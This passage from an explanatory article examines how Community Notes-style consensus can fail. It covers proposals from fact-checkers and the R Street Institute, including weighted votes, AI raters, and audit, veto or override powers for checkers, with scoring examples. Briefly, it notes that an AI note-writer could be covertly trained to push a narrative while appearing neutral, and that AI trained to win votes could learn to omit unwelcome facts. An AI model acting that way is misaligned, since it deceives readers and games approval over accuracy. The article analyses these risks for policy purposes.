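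The Board doubted that consensus tracks accuracy, but it did not find that it doesn't. It did not evaluate how well notes work in the United States, and it had little data from Meta's own system, so it relied mostly on research about X. But its opinion also describes how consensus could fail even without fake accounts. Two dominant groups that disagree on most issues may share a prejudice against a minority, and their agreement could get a misleading note about that minority approved. A checking panel drawn from the same two groups might approve it too, so balancing the panel only between left and right would not be enough.

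The Board also warned that AI writers trained on similar data could make the reasoning in notes more uniform, and that a malicious operator could train one to favour a particular narrative while appearing neutral. Meta told the Board that it does not plan to let AI systems submit notes.

Professional fact-checkers asked for a larger role. The news agency Agence France-Presse told the Board that including them could make notes more accurate and relevant. The European Fact-Checking Standards Network proposed a "fast lane", in which the platform might automatically approve fact-checkers' notes, give their votes more weight or have them check one another's notes. Full Fact wanted a fast track for urgent threats and called X's use of AI to review AI-written notes "a faded facsimile of a viable model".

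Fact-checkers have an interest in the outcome, since platforms have been reducing their funding. Full Fact also suggests using generative AI to combine unpublished notes into one, as the Supernotes system does, and training the AI to win enough votes through clarity, sourcing and balance. Such training could also teach the AI to leave out unwelcome facts, which is the problem Full Fact wants to prevent.

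Giving fact-checkers' votes more weight might achieve less than it seems. Suppose five green raters call an accurate note "helpful" and five orange raters call it "not helpful". With the baseline of 0.2 from the earlier examples, the note scores about 0.30. A fact-checker then votes "helpful", and that vote counts five times.

| Fact-checker's position on the viewpoint axis | Helpfulness score | Result |
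|---|---|---|
| With the green camp | 0.30 | Still hidden |
| In the centre | 0.46 | Approved, narrowly |

In this simple version of the scoring model, if the fact-checker usually votes with green raters, the algorithm treats the extra weight as more green support. The vote changes the result only if the fact-checker's past ratings put them near the centre, and the proposal then overrules the orange camp by showing a note that every orange rater rejected.

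The R Street Institute opposes having officially approved fact-checkers decide what is accurate. It argues that the European model gives governments a way to pressure private speech, and cites *NRA v. Vullo*, in which the US Supreme Court held that officials may not use regulatory power to coerce companies into suppressing speech the officials dislike. This argument against government control does not apply to a company that freely hires outside auditors. In the think tank's own data, AI writers frequently cite Reuters, Snopes and PolitiFact, so notes would lose good sources if professional checking disappeared.

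The R Street Institute would rather add AI raters. Several models, trained on past ratings from different parts of the political spectrum, would give new notes a first assessment. Their votes would count for less than human votes, X would label them in the data, and someone would regularly review them for bias.

AI raters could get notes through the queue faster, and giving their votes less weight would leave people with more control. But models that learn to vote like past raters would also learn the raters' mistakes. To check accuracy, the models would need to be trained on independent grades instead of votes.

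### How much power to give a checker

A checker could publish an audit, advise raters, veto notes or overrule a rejection. These powers take increasing amounts of authority from raters.

| Power | What raters lose | What accuracy could gain |
|---|---|---|
| Published audit | No decisions | A known error rate, and better notes later if X acts on the results |
| Advisory finding | Some influence over one another's votes | Fewer missed errors, if the findings are right and raters use them |
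| Veto over approved notes | The final decision to show a note | The largest immediate cut in displayed errors |
| Power to show rejected notes | The ability to keep a note hidden | Corrections that one camp would otherwise block |

An audit is the easiest option to accept because it changes no votes. The auditors could include fact-checkers, subject experts and a mixed panel, and publish their evidence for each ruling. In the AP-NORC survey, 71% of people said that for information they consider factual, an explanation of how it was gathered was very or extremely important. But readers have already seen the mistaken notes by the time an audit finds them.

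Advice to raters could prevent some of those errors, but it can work almost like a veto. A note that both camps rate 0.8 on average scores about 0.6. If a checker finds the note wrong and persuades a quarter of raters in each camp to vote "not helpful", the averages fall to 0.6 and the score to the approval threshold of 0.4. If only one camp trusts the checker, about half of that camp would have to change their votes for the score to fall that far.

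People may follow such advice even when it is wrong. He and colleagues had 705 Americans rate their trust in political headlines before and after using a chatbot with a left-wing or right-wing slant. The chatbots changed people's trust even when the slant differed from the user's politics, and even when the answers were wrong or inconclusive. An older experiment, *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (2023), found that people became more likely to believe false headlines when the AI was unsure about them. A "could not verify" finding may therefore affect votes in ways the checker did not intend.

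The participants in these experiments judged headlines, and Community Notes raters may be more sceptical. Still, X should show raters the evidence before the checker's conclusion.

Advice could also discourage people from rating at all if they think an AI verdict has already settled the matter. Indicator describes a working paper in which Zhou and Hou found that, after Grok launched on X, note requests, contributors, new notes and ratings all fell below the trend from the previous three months. Other events may have contributed to the drop, but Indicator warns that Grok could make the programme redundant.

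A veto prevents more errors because it doesn't depend on raters' reactions. It would be easiest to defend for AI-written drafts that nobody has rated yet. Vetoing a note that both camps have approved needs a much better justification, because it implies that both are wrong. X could reserve the veto for clear errors, such as a linked source that contradicts the note, and require reviewers chosen by different political camps to agree. Subtler errors would get through, but either side would find it harder to use the veto against notes it dislikes.

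The power to show an accurate note that one camp has rejected takes the most authority from raters. It is also the only one of these powers that could have put a correction on the Los Angeles ballot posts, whose notes raters had not approved. The checker would be overruling people who already suspect the authorities of lying about the subject. A panel that includes members they trust might persuade some of them, but they could easily take a ruling from Grok or a fact-checking organisation as further proof of a cover-up.
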